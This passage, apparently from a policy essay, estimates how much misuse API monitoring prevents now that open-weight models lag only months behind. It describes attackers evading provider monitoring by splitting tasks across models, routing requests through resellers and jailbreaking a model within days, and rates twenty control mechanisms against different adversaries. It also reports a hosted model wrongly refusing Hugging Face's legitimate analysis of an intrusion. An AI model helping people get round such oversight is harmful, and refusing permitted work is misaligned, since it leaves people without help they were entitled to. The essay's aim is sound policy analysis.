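Misuse also has to be caught in time to count as stopped. Anthropic caught the espionage group of September 2025, but a handful of its intrusions had already succeeded, and those count as failures.

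Open-weight models also lower c. Someone who starts with a downloaded model never gets a refusal and so isn't counted in d. If c halves to 0.4 while d rises to 0.9, the share prevented drops to 0.02.

The formula's serious weakness is that it treats the three numbers as independent and every attempt as equally harmful. Suppose half the 80 API users are unskilled people who give up when refused, and half are skilled people who always find another model. If the provider blocks 80% of the unskilled and 20% of the skilled, it prevents 32 attempts in 100, all of them by unskilled people. If skilled attackers cause 90% of the damage, the provider has prevented only about 6% of the damage. The formula also ignores people who never try because they expect to be caught.

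### Why each ability spreads and new ones appear

Displacement rises as an ability gets cheaper to reproduce. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why every ability gets cheaper to reproduce, and why the largest developers still keep reaching new ones first.

In their model, developers spend money on computation, and more computation produces better performance. As chips get cheaper and training methods get more efficient, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. This is the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. There is also a performance effect, in which a given budget buys a better model each year, so the biggest spenders move ahead too.

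Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years, and that the computation needed for a given result in image recognition halved every nine months. If language models followed the same rates, a result that cost $100 million would cost about $8 million two years later. A developer that still spent $100 million could then get a result that would have cost about $1.3 billion at the start.

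Dangerous abilities will therefore probably appear first in the models of a few large companies, which governments can oversee. Pilz and colleagues conclude that such oversight addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". They want governments and developers to use that time to evaluate the risk and prepare defences.

The lag can shrink when a task has a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model adds nothing useful, so smaller developers catch up completely. It can also shrink when a developer publishes its weights, which gives everyone the result of its investment at once. This is why the lag is now a matter of months. Criminals can get a model like Kimi K3 as soon as a company as well funded as Moonshot publishes one, without waiting until they can afford to train their own.

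Suppose an open-weight model matches a new ability six months after it first appears, and API control prevents 30% of the ability's misuse before then and 4% afterwards. Over the first two years, API control would prevent an average of about 11%. Leading developers keep adding new abilities, so at any moment API control covers the newest ones and little else.

An attacker with money to spend may be able to shorten the lag further. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a weaker model can partly catch up by using more computation per answer. One technique let a four-billion-parameter model perform about as well as OpenAI's much larger o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Goemans and colleagues, who mostly work at Google DeepMind, warn that criminals may turn to open-weight models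 rather than jailbreak a hosted one. But a criminal who jailbreaks a hosted model can also give it more computation, so the gap narrows only where extra computation helps the weaker model more.

### How the controls hold up against stronger users

Evidence on p is scarce because providers rarely publish what they miss. Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy instead covers which controls exist and whom they could stop.

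Of Ansari's twenty mechanisms, six monitor use, seven verify what happened (such as by signing the record of an agent's actions) and seven enforce rules. Fifteen are already in commercial use. Ansari put two more at two to three years away and another two at five to ten years, and called the remaining one speculative. The ratings are based on the published documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a lighter survey of Amazon's.

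Ansari then rated each mechanism against twelve adversaries, one for each combination of three resource levels and four roles: the model's developer, the deployer that runs it, the user, and someone who fine-tunes it. Of the 20 mechanisms, 13 were adequate against a user with few resources, six against a user with moderate resources, and three against a state-level user.

The mechanisms performed worst against a state-level deployer, meaning a government that runs the model itself. Seventeen were inadequate, and the other three offered only partial protection: sealed hardware that proves which program is running, signed records of tool use, and rate limits.

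Having 13 adequate mechanisms out of 20 doesn't mean a 65% chance of stopping someone, because one good filter may matter more than ten ways of keeping records. Ansari worked from documents and did not test the mechanisms with attacks. Where companies' versions differed, Ansari generally rated the strongest, whereas a real attacker would look for the weakest. The ratings also depend on judgment. The standard measure of agreement with the second rater was 0.74, but a stricter version gave 0.53. The taxonomy covers large commercial providers, so it is relevant to p but barely to d.

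### Four kinds of misuse

The values below are rough judgments that fit the available evidence, and any of them could be badly wrong. They are more useful for showing which value limits the result than for estimating the result.

| Kind of misuse | c | p | d | Share prevented | What limits it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass fraud | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1% | Displacement |
| Intrusion by low-skilled users | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 12% | Displacement |
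| Advanced cyber or biological work | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 43% | Detection, until open-weight models catch up |
| State programmes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2% | Coverage |

**Mass fraud** is close to a performance ceiling, because a better model adds little once a victim can't tell a fake letter from a real one. A model that writes such letters can run on a good laptop. Detection is also hard because a fraudulent payment reminder looks much like an honest one. A provider might notice an account that requests thousands of near-identical letters, but even perfect coverage and detection would prevent only 10% of attempts if d is 0.9.

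The evidence for that value of d is thin. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reported in May that North Korean groups stole billions of dollars in digital assets in 2025 while making heavy use of "AI-powered deception". This confirms that AI helps with fraud, but it doesn't show which models the groups used. The estimate rests mainly on what small models can do. It may be too high for scams in which the fraudster talks to a victim for weeks, because a stronger model could still help with those.

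### The South Korean bank intrusions

The best recent test of displacement among low-skilled hackers comes from South Korea. From late September to early October 2026, an attacker stole customer data from several financial companies, including the details of about 25,000 people from Shinhan Bank and about 40,000 from Yegaram Savings Bank. By 22 October regulators had confirmed hacking incidents at 16 financial companies, exposing about 100,000 people, according to Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*. It isn't clear how many of the incidents the same attacker caused.

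CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published on 7 October, links the attacks to one network address. It also reports that the attacker had left folders containing the histories of their AI sessions open to anyone on the internet. Coker (2026) describes the contents in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*.

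The main tool was ARTEX, an AI agent for penetration testing that a Chinese engineer had published as open source earlier in the year. ARTEX needs an external model, and this attacker connected it mainly to DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The attacker also used Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which was about six weeks old, and xAI's Grok 4.6 in additional Claude Code sessions.

Claude's part is harder to establish. According to press reports, the attacker asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data and had it draft a résumé. But users can connect Claude Code to other companies' models, as this attacker did. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) notes that the published account doesn't specify which model was used in the remaining sessions. Anthropic didn't respond to a request for comment, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based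 Actor With AI Agent* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any suspicious requests reached Anthropic's classifiers.

The case bears on each term of the formula:

- **Coverage:** The attacker doesn't seem to have run the main model at home. CrowdStrike thinks the DeepSeek requests probably went through a reseller. Somebody's servers handled the prompts, and whoever ran them could have read them. What the case lacks is any sign that anyone did.
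- **Detection:** No provider has said that it stopped the attacker or raised an alarm. The evidence came from the attacker's own carelessness.
- **Displacement:** DeepSeek's model was good enough for these targets. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Moon that AI had supplied "all of it", including the skills to find flaws in websites and exploit them.

This attack doesn't measure d, because nobody knows whether Claude or another model refused the attacker first. An attacker who chose DeepSeek for its price would have left the same traces. The targets were also weak. According to Coker, the attacker got in through a loan inquiry service for brokers at one bank and a mobile work system for employees at another. Meyers blamed the poor security of such systems, though his employer, CrowdStrike, sells security. A better-defended bank might have required a better model, so the estimate of d is 0.7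 rather than 0.9.

The attacker may also have been more experienced than the coverage suggests, since the résumé was for a security researcher. But South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, concluded that AI now lets people without special skills hack easily (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*).

On 8 October ARTEX's developer announced that it would become closed source because of the misuse, and its page disappeared from GitHub, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). People who had already copied the program still have it, but unlike published weights, it needs a model that someone has to supply. A provider that recognised ARTEX's requests could cut it off, but the user would then connect it to a different model.

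### Advanced cyber and biological work

API control prevents the most misuse where hosted models are clearly better than the alternatives, as they were at exploiting browser flaws in the British and American government tests of Kimi K3. An attacker refused by the public version of Fable 5 can get help from a weaker model or switch to K3, but neither is a full substitute, so d is low.

Detection is then the main limit. Fable 5's wide safety margin and the failed bounty programme suggest that p is fairly high against ordinary attackers. It is lower against patient ones, as the UK's AI Security Institute showed by jailbreaking the model within days. Attackers can also get around the controls by splitting a task between models, as testers hired by Anthropic did with Fable 5.1 and a weaker model. The formula fits this case badly, because it assumes that an attempt succeeds either at the API or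 elsewhere, and these attempts succeeded by using both.

How long d stays low depends on the lag, which has recently been about four to seven months for hacking. In the table, the share prevented falls from 43% to 11% once d reaches 0.8.

Delay helps when defenders can use the extra time. If a company repairs a flaw while only vetted customers have the strongest model, attackers can't exploit that flaw once similar models are available to everyone. Pilz and colleagues recommend using leading models this way, but warn that biotechnology may greatly favour attackers, since a stronger model may not help defenders enough.

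The estimate is also weakest for biology. GLM-5.2 blocks fewer biology questions than American models do, but a model that answers more questions doesn't necessarily give useful help. Even with good instructions, a person still needs materials and laboratory skill, so switching to another model doesn't guarantee success. Where a single success could kill a great many people, preventing 43% of attempts would be poor protection.

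### State programmes

A state can largely choose its own c, because it can afford to run the largest open-weight models on its own servers and can keep its most sensitive work there.

Some state-linked groups have begun to run language models locally. In 2026 Genians, a South Korean security firm, found several signs that the North Korean group Kimsuky was using and experimenting with local models, including a set-up that looks up documents before answering. OECD's *North Korean Hacking Group Uses AI Tools to Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in its incident database, also mentions GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI never published. If the entry is right, the group used both local and closed models, but its summary is AI-generated, so that detail deserves some caution.

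States still use monitored services as well. *AI-Driven Deepfake-Based Military ID Forgery APT Campaign* describes a phishing attack, detected by Genians in July 2025, in which a state-sponsored group had used ChatGPT to make fake images of South Korean military identity cards. The Chinese, Russian and Iranian cases in Anthropic's reports are further examples. A c of 0.2 may therefore be too low for everyday hacking, though it seems plausible for a secret weapons programme.

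A ban is unlikely to hold a state back for long. But a state group that uses an API leaves evidence with the provider, a benefit the formula omits. Anthropic could warn the targets of the 2025 espionage campaign because it had the attackers' conversations. If the attackers had run their own model, the victims would have had to discover the intrusion themselves.

### Why attackers still use monitored services

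Criminals and spies still send their plans to companies that read them, even though open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. One explanation is quality, since open-weight models trail furthest on long tasks, such as real intrusions. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba suggest that even a company with strong models of its own wanted Claude's answers.

Convenience probably matters as much. Running Kimi K3 takes data-centre hardware, whereas an API account needs a card number. The attacker in South Korea used several companies' models, and there are no reports that the attacker hosted any of them. People also stick with tools they know, and that attacker kept using Claude Code even with other companies' models behind it, perhaps because it manages long jobs well.

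Being caught also has few consequences, because a banned user can soon buy or steal another account. Cyber Daily's *AI now 'embedded' within the cyber adversary ecosystem* (2026), on CrowdStrike's August threat report, lists access to AI models as one of three areas in which attackers now commonly use AI. Attackers would risk more if bans usually led to arrests, but those in countries that don't cooperate with the provider's government have little to fear.

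Many of the requests attackers make look harmless, such as those for résumés, translations and ordinary code. Attackers can send the incriminating requests to a model that won't refuse them, so a provider may see much of an attacker's traffic without recognizing the attack.

Part of the puzzle may come from how the evidence is collected, however. Most public evidence on attackers' use of AI comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which can only report on people who used their services. It leaves out attackers who went straight to a downloaded model, so c looks higher than it is. CrowdStrike's evidence from South Korea is valuable because it came from the attacker's server and showed several models side by side. The attacker used DeepSeek's model for most of the work. This is only one case, but data from a few dozen such servers would give a better estimate of c than any provider's threat report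 can.

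## What could prolong API control, and at what cost?

Common rules for every provider and host would probably make API control work better. Keeping strong models unpublished would do more, but American law largely does not restrict published software, and the strongest downloadable models come from China. The main proposals might lengthen the capability lag by months, so much depends on whether banks, hospitals and software makers use that time to strengthen their defences. The measures that give the most control would also do the most harm to privacy and competition.

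### Common rules for API providers

Each provider decides whom to check and what to tell its competitors. With a common minimum standard, someone who lost an account at one company would find it harder to open another at a laxer one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a strict version, though for companies that rent out large amounts of computing. These companies would verify their big customers, log all use under each customer's identity, check names against global watchlists and refuse anyone they hadn't verified.

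Providers have begun sharing information, but mostly about a threat to their own business. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were using an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to help each other detect distillation. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* reports that the White House promised that month to tell AI companies what it knew about distillation campaigns. Just Security reports that the DAAMTA bill would add a voluntary, confidential channel for companies to share information with the government.

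Sharing would help most against attackers who divide their work, because no provider sees the whole attack. The South Korean bank intruder used models from at least three companies, and Anthropic's hired testers got a working exploit by combining Fable 5.1 with a weaker model. But two of the three companies in the Korean case were Chinese, and an American law requiring reports would be hard to enforce against them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a similar weakness in checks on rented computing, where a customer can split the work among several companies or countries.

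Congress has concentrated on developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, would require large developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) excludes risks from information that people can already find in similar form from a source other than another AI model. A developer presumably couldn't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that Kimi K3 gives the same one, although that answer would score zero on Anthropic's jailbreak scale.

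### The same rules for hosts

If the law required all hosts to check customers and filter requests, strict hosts would no longer lose business to lax ones, at least within one country.

Existing proposals address part of the problem. CNAS (2026) recommended in June that the Commerce Department write security-testing practices for cloud companies that deploy models from "untrusted third parties", and publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. These measures focus more on dangers in the models than on dangerous customers. An article in War on the Rocks proposed that Congress extend software liability to the distribution of AI models. Liability for customers' attacks would give hosts a reason to watch for them, though the article's author was unsure how much responsibility a platform like Hugging Face should bear.

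Strict rules could also push customers towards worse hosts. Dean Ball, who runs strategic futures at OpenAI and used to advise the White House on AI, warned that scaring the big cloud companies away from Chinese models would "drive startups to sketchier providers". The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks more generally whether restricting one provider controls an AI capability or only determines who can easily access it.

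Making a model harder to reach still has some value, because unskilled users may give up. The rules would also work better for a model as big as K3, which few companies can serve, than for one that fits on a gaming computer.

### Limits on publishing weights

A government could test each highly capable model and forbid the developer to publish one that fails. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in July for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, but opposed a blanket ban on open weights. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes admitting models to the American market only if they pass.

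The difficulty is enforcement. Tech Policy Press quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights spread around the world in minutes and that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. The article responds that safety reviews are ineffective unless someone can restrict the models that fail, which is true but doesn't make the restriction possible.

Testing therefore has to happen before publication, and Chinese developers have to take part. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. China already requires developers to pass a government review before offering a model to the public there, but that review covers political content, not misuse. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was weighing export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Such restrictions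 would probably prolong API control more than anything Washington could do alone.

### What American law allows

Export law is an awkward tool for prolonging API control because it generally doesn't cover freely published software. The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 limited exports of model weights but likewise exempted models that anyone could download, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Commerce Department wrote the exclusion for published software and could try to narrow it, but Harvard Law Review notes that the exclusion reflects free-speech values, so a court might object.

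Emergency powers have a similar gap. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president block many foreign transactions, but exempts "informational materials", such as publications and films. Stout points out that courts relied on this exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. If the US government used IEEPA against a free model file, it would have to persuade a court that the file isn't informational material.

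The First Amendment underlies both exemptions, and the main precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court sided with Bernstein because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, as mathematicians use equations. The court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled, so the opinion has no legal force. Two other appeals courts also treated source code as speech, in *Junger* (2000) and *Corley* (2001), but the *Corley* court upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs.

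Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that these cases don't protect weights. Programmers can read source code, but even experts can't learn what a model's billions of weights mean by reading them. People mainly use weights to make a machine do something. But digital-rights groups and academics had warned the government that controls on publishing weights might unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue.

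Rozenshtein does allow exceptions. People may have a right to use a model, just as the government couldn't ban a video game merely because nobody reads its machine code. In 2024 Rozenshtein thought this gave little protection to weights, since most people used hosted models. The exception is arguably stronger now that more organisations run their own copies, and would be strongest for people whom hosted services turn away.

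### The case for openness

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter Microsoft organised in July 2026, opposes restrictions on open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find flaws and develop safeguards only if they can examine the models. Many signatories also have money at stake, because they sell chips, hosting or products built on open models.

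The best example for supporters of open models is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July break-in. The company had first asked a closed American model to analyse the intrusion, but the model's safeguards misclassified the request as hacking and blocked it. Running GLM-5.2 on its own machines also kept the evidence in-house. Stout adds that the US defence research agency DARPA published the bug-finding systems from its AI Cyber Challenge as open source, and that open models may be the only affordable way to check emails and logs on billions of devices.

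Earlier security tools also give some support. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write for the Knight First Amendment Institute that software has long found certain vulnerabilities at a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, and they mainly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do.

Amodei agrees that open models help businesses and researchers but doubts that openness always favours defence. In biology, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Hugging Face's experience doesn't resolve this concern about biology, because it involved one company repairing its own computers.

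### Ball against open weights, Stout against restricting them

Ball set out a different, mainly economic objection on 17 July, the day after K3 appeared, in a post that onusoz (2026) reproduced. Ball praised the model and thought it made the world only slightly more dangerous. According to cloudmagazin (2026), Ball later argued that open models spread AI about as quickly as closed ones but slow progress at the frontier, because nobody will spend billions on a model that a free competitor will soon match. If open models won, Ball expected that governments would have to pay for AI as public infrastructure, an outcome the post called "full AI communism".

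Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes Ball as personally supportive of open models, and Ball dismissed the idea of banning them. The post does serve OpenAI's commercial interest, though OpenAI also signed the letter defending open weights.

Stout replies that a cheap substitute doesn't end private investment. Linux copied many functions of Windows and macOS, and companies built Android and much of the cloud business on top of it. Free models are little threat if customers keep paying for the best ones, and customers who leave have decided that the extra quality isn't worth the price.

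Stout would therefore police API access rather than the models themselves, because the API's owner can prevent abuse more cheaply than anyone else. Courts are also more likely to accept rules about services and transactions than a ban on a file. Under Stout's proposal, developers would secure their own laboratories, trade law would cover complaints about unfair trade, and defensive tools would be allowed to spread.

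This plan is a good one against distillation, but it has no way to stop someone who never uses an API. Stout relies on better defences for those cases. Ball's argument matters for API control whether or not communism follows, because API control covers new abilities only while a few companies can afford to stay ahead. So far they have kept investing, even though their lead has shrunk to months.

Access limits can hurt that investment too. Ball argued in June that developers earn back their costs in the few months after a release, and that nobody will build a $100 billion data centre to serve a hundred government-approved companies (quoted in Willison, 2026).

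### Measures against Chinese developers

The House chairmen's November report makes twelve recommendations. According to Smalley, they include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and creating an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. In August, senators from both parties introduced the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill against distillation by foreign adversaries.

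A procurement ban could reduce American dependence on China, which is the chairmen's main aim. It would do little to prevent misuse because, as Amodei points out, people who want to launch attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The Atlantic Council asks how a wider ban would treat a copy of a Chinese model on a company's own servers, a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or a derivative on a European host.

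The US has already tried something like sanctions. Z.AI is on the Entity List, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, yet its GLM-5.2 model was among the ten most-used on OpenRouter in June. Financial sanctions would have few payments to block, since Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing.

The chairmen also want an American open-weight initiative, which would solve the problem of dependence on Chinese models by giving companies an alternative. But it would make the API control problem slightly worse, because nobody could monitor or withdraw downloaded American models either.

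### Checks built into chips

A chip could count the operations it performs and stop when it has used up a licensed allowance. Supporters of limits on AI training, and of treaties to enforce them, like this idea because it would work wherever the chip went. Ansari describes a design that scatters 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use fewer than 400 million transistors, less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, so lack of space wouldn't rule out the design.

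The obstacles are tampering and time. H100s already contain counters, but engineers designed them for debugging, and someone who controls the chip's firmware can tamper with them. A more tamper-resistant version doesn't exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop one, then four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. The total is five and a half to eight years, compared with a capability lag of four to eight months. Other countries are also building their own chip industries, which weakens any rule that depends on a few manufacturers.

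Counting operations also wouldn't reveal what a model is doing, since a ransomware gang and a hospital might use the same number. Chip checks could slow the training of the next open-weight model, which needs a very large cluster, but they wouldn't identify misuse of a model that already exists.

Ordinary export controls work sooner. Amodei considers them the most efficient way to keep Chinese models behind. Stout is sceptical and cites a study of American controls on China from 2007. It found that targeted imports fell at first, but the affected Chinese firms then spent more on research and filed more patents. Export controls may even have encouraged the open publishing of Chinese models. Ball suspects the Chinese government allows it partly because the country lacks the computing power to serve customers.

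### Using the lag

Helen Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, suggests a different goal. She distinguishes monitoring the most advanced models, which only a few companies can build, from permanently restricting a particular ability. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrank every year, as the cost of reproducing an AI ability does, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary households.

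Toner calls the time before an ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines the goal of adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an ability that has already spread to a given extent.

To defend against hacking, Toner's proposals include warning the operators of critical infrastructure and helping them change their practices, building the best models into defensive software, and planning for recovery from large attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan would add AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals and power grids, which can't afford the testing that technology companies do. For biological threats, the list includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks earlier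 and preparing vaccines that work against many viruses.

Some of this can be done in a few months. A software company can patch a known flaw in that time, and the South Korean banks could presumably have secured the loan inquiry service and mobile work system that let the attacker in. Vaccines and hospital systems take years. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so anyone who waited for the announcement before starting a large project was too late.

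That makes early warning valuable. Toner would lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities before they arrive and by modestly delaying open releases. In 2025 Toner judged that models able to help novices make known pathogens were already foreseeable. If so, governments have had more than a year's notice.

The earlier two-year example shows why defences matter so much. In it, API control with a six-month lag stopped about 11% of attempts. Doubling the lag to twelve months raises that to 17%. If the lag stayed at six months but better defences made half the remaining attempts fail, about 55% of all attempts would fail. The figure of one half is invented, but defences work against every attacker, including those who never use an API.

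Governments have put less effort into building better defences than into controlling AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest this is because defences need laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas the president can act alone against a few companies. Toner admits that if several dangers arrive at once, or AI advances very quickly, the buffer may be too short for any plan.

### What success would cost

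A system that identified every user and kept every prompt would hold an intimate record of people's lives, since they ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages. Ansari's study of inference notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on privacy far more than monitoring training runs. Child-safety law could also bring about something like universal identification. The GUARD Act, a child-safety bill that a Senate committee approved 22 to 0 in spring 2026, would require age checks for chatbot users. Critics quoted in IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?* (2026) say people would have to show ID or scan their faces even for help with algebra.

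A blacklist shared between AI companies would make mistaken bans more harmful. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, and those people could at least use a competitor while they waited. With a shared list, one company's mistake could shut a person out of every major service. The list would need an appeals process with a deadline, and a successful appeal would have to clear the person's name everywhere at once.

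Governments may also use the controls against people they dislike. In June the Commerce Department cut off everyone's access to two models by private letter, months after what Lawfare called a "legally dubious" attempt to brand Anthropic a supply chain risk. Ball predicted a quieter method for Chinese models, in which agencies issue warnings that "needn't be that well justified" until regulated companies back away from the models. Operation Choke Point put similar pressure on banks. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override whenever the government restricts a model. These safeguards would slow an emergency order somewhat, but that seems acceptable.

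Any of these duties would burden small companies more than large ones, because setting up a verification department costs about the same for a thousand customers as for a million. Stout warns that a ban on open models would give a few American firms a legally protected market. Just Security accuses Anthropic of seeking an indirect way to remove its open-source competitors. Anthropic denies wanting protection, and the testing plans Amodei supports would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Such exemptions would help, provided the threshold rises as ordinary models improve.

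Finally, stricter control can shrink the share of use that providers see. According to Lawfare, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order and promoted it as a model without borders. The model must have been ready beforehand, but the order gave Z.AI a sales argument. As a hypothetical example, a provider might tighten its filters and stop 60% of the misuse attempts it sees instead of 50%. If users tire of refusals and the share of attempts that pass through monitored APIs falls from 80% to 60%, the provider stops 36% of all attempts, down from 40%. It also loses honest customers who are tired of refusals, and with them some of the revenue that keeps its models ahead.
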